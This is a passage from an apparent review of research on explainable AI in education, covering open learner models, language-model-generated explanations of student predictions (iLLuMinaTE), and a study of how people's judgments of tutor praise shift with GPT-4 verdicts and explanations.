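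A follow-up study adapted the explanations to students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. According to *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), these students used the adapted explanations more than the original ones, felt they understood the hints better, and learned more from the applet. This is some of the best evidence in the field, because the study measured learning and the researchers set out to change only the explanations. It shows that the form of an explanation can affect learning, but because it compared two kinds of explanation, it doesn't show how much these students would have learned without any.

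### Letting students see and challenge the estimate

An *open learner model* lets students see a tutoring program's current estimate of what they know. The physics student might see a bar for each topic, with vectors at 79% and forces at 35%. Some programs let her change the forces figure if she thinks it is too low. A more cautious design could let her contest it by answering another question.

The display can show the same figure the program uses to choose her next exercise, so the 35% need not be an approximation. She can also compare it with her own view of what she knows. The display does not have to explain how the program arrived at the figure. Bayesian knowledge tracing suits this kind of display well because it already keeps a probability of mastery for every skill.

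Some evidence suggests that open learner models help people learn. Conati and colleagues describe a study by Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven in which an open learner model had a positive effect in a program that taught algebra and self-assessment. In a preliminary study, Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta and Evi Chryssafidou found that an open learner model helped people practising for job interviews improve their skills and assess themselves more accurately. These results concern the display of an estimate and may not carry over to a list of SHAP values.

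Conati and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutoring program more when they could not edit its estimates of them. Perhaps an estimate they can change looks less like a measurement. If this pattern holds, a university that chose the design students trusted most would take away their chance to correct the program's mistakes.

### Explanations that students prefer

Most studies of explanations for students measure students' opinions of the explanations. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) uses a language model to turn the output of a post-hoc method into advice. A chain of prompts, based on social science theories like those Miller surveyed, has the language model connect causes with the prediction, select which causes to mention and present them to the student. The researchers tried it with three explanation methods, three language models and eight prompting strategies on 315 students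 from three courses, producing 21,915 explanations.

The researchers then showed examples to 114 university students, who significantly preferred the written explanations to the direct output of LIME, CEM and a variant called MC-LIME. The students could also name actions that might improve their results. But the researchers did not follow them through a course to see whether they took those actions or got better marks. The reported performance gains came from simulation.

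The text can also be wrong because the language model may misstate what LIME found, or because LIME may have misdescribed the predicting model. *iLLuMinaTE* checked how well the language models followed their instructions, which does not show that the underlying explanation was faithful. The paper lists the variation between explanation methods as an unsolved problem. If LIME and SHAP lead to different advice about whether a student should attempt more quiz problems, a fluent paragraph based on only one of them will hide the difference from her.

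### Judging a tutor's praise

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. After a short lesson on effective praise, which should be specific and credit the student's effort rather than talent, the participants judged whether tutors had praised students well. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided on the right answers.

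The language model GPT-4 gave a verdict on each tutor's response, either alone or with an explanation. The explanation was a written reason, highlighted phrases in the response, or both. Every participant judged 20 responses with each kind of help, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right about 80% of them.

| Help | Accuracy: tutors, others | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong: tutors, others | Seconds per response: tutors, others |
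|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 71% | 52%, 54% | 6.7, 7.2 |
| Verdict | 70%, 74% | 66%, 76% | 5.9, 6.9 |
| Verdict and written reason | 73%, 75% | 75%, 80% | 10.3, 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 71%, 76% | 65%, 79% | 11.1, 12.6 |
| Verdict, reason and highlights | 73%, 77% | 72%, 84% | 11.9, 12.1 |

Neither written reasons nor highlights significantly improved people's accuracy over seeing the AI's verdict alone, and both made people much slower. Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong verdicts. These results agree with the wider research on decisions, in which explanations mostly add little to a prediction.

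The figures for wrong verdicts overstate the AI's effect, because participants got more than half of these cases wrong without any AI. The verdict alone accounts for an increase of 14 percentage points among tutors and 22 among the others. Each figure is also based on only four cases per person.

The online participants did better overall than the trained tutors because they deferred to the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, higher than either group's average with any kind of help. Tutors rejected more of the wrong verdicts, so they might have scored higher than the online participants if the AI had been less accurate. The experiment measured agreement with experts about praise, and no student's learning depended on the answers.
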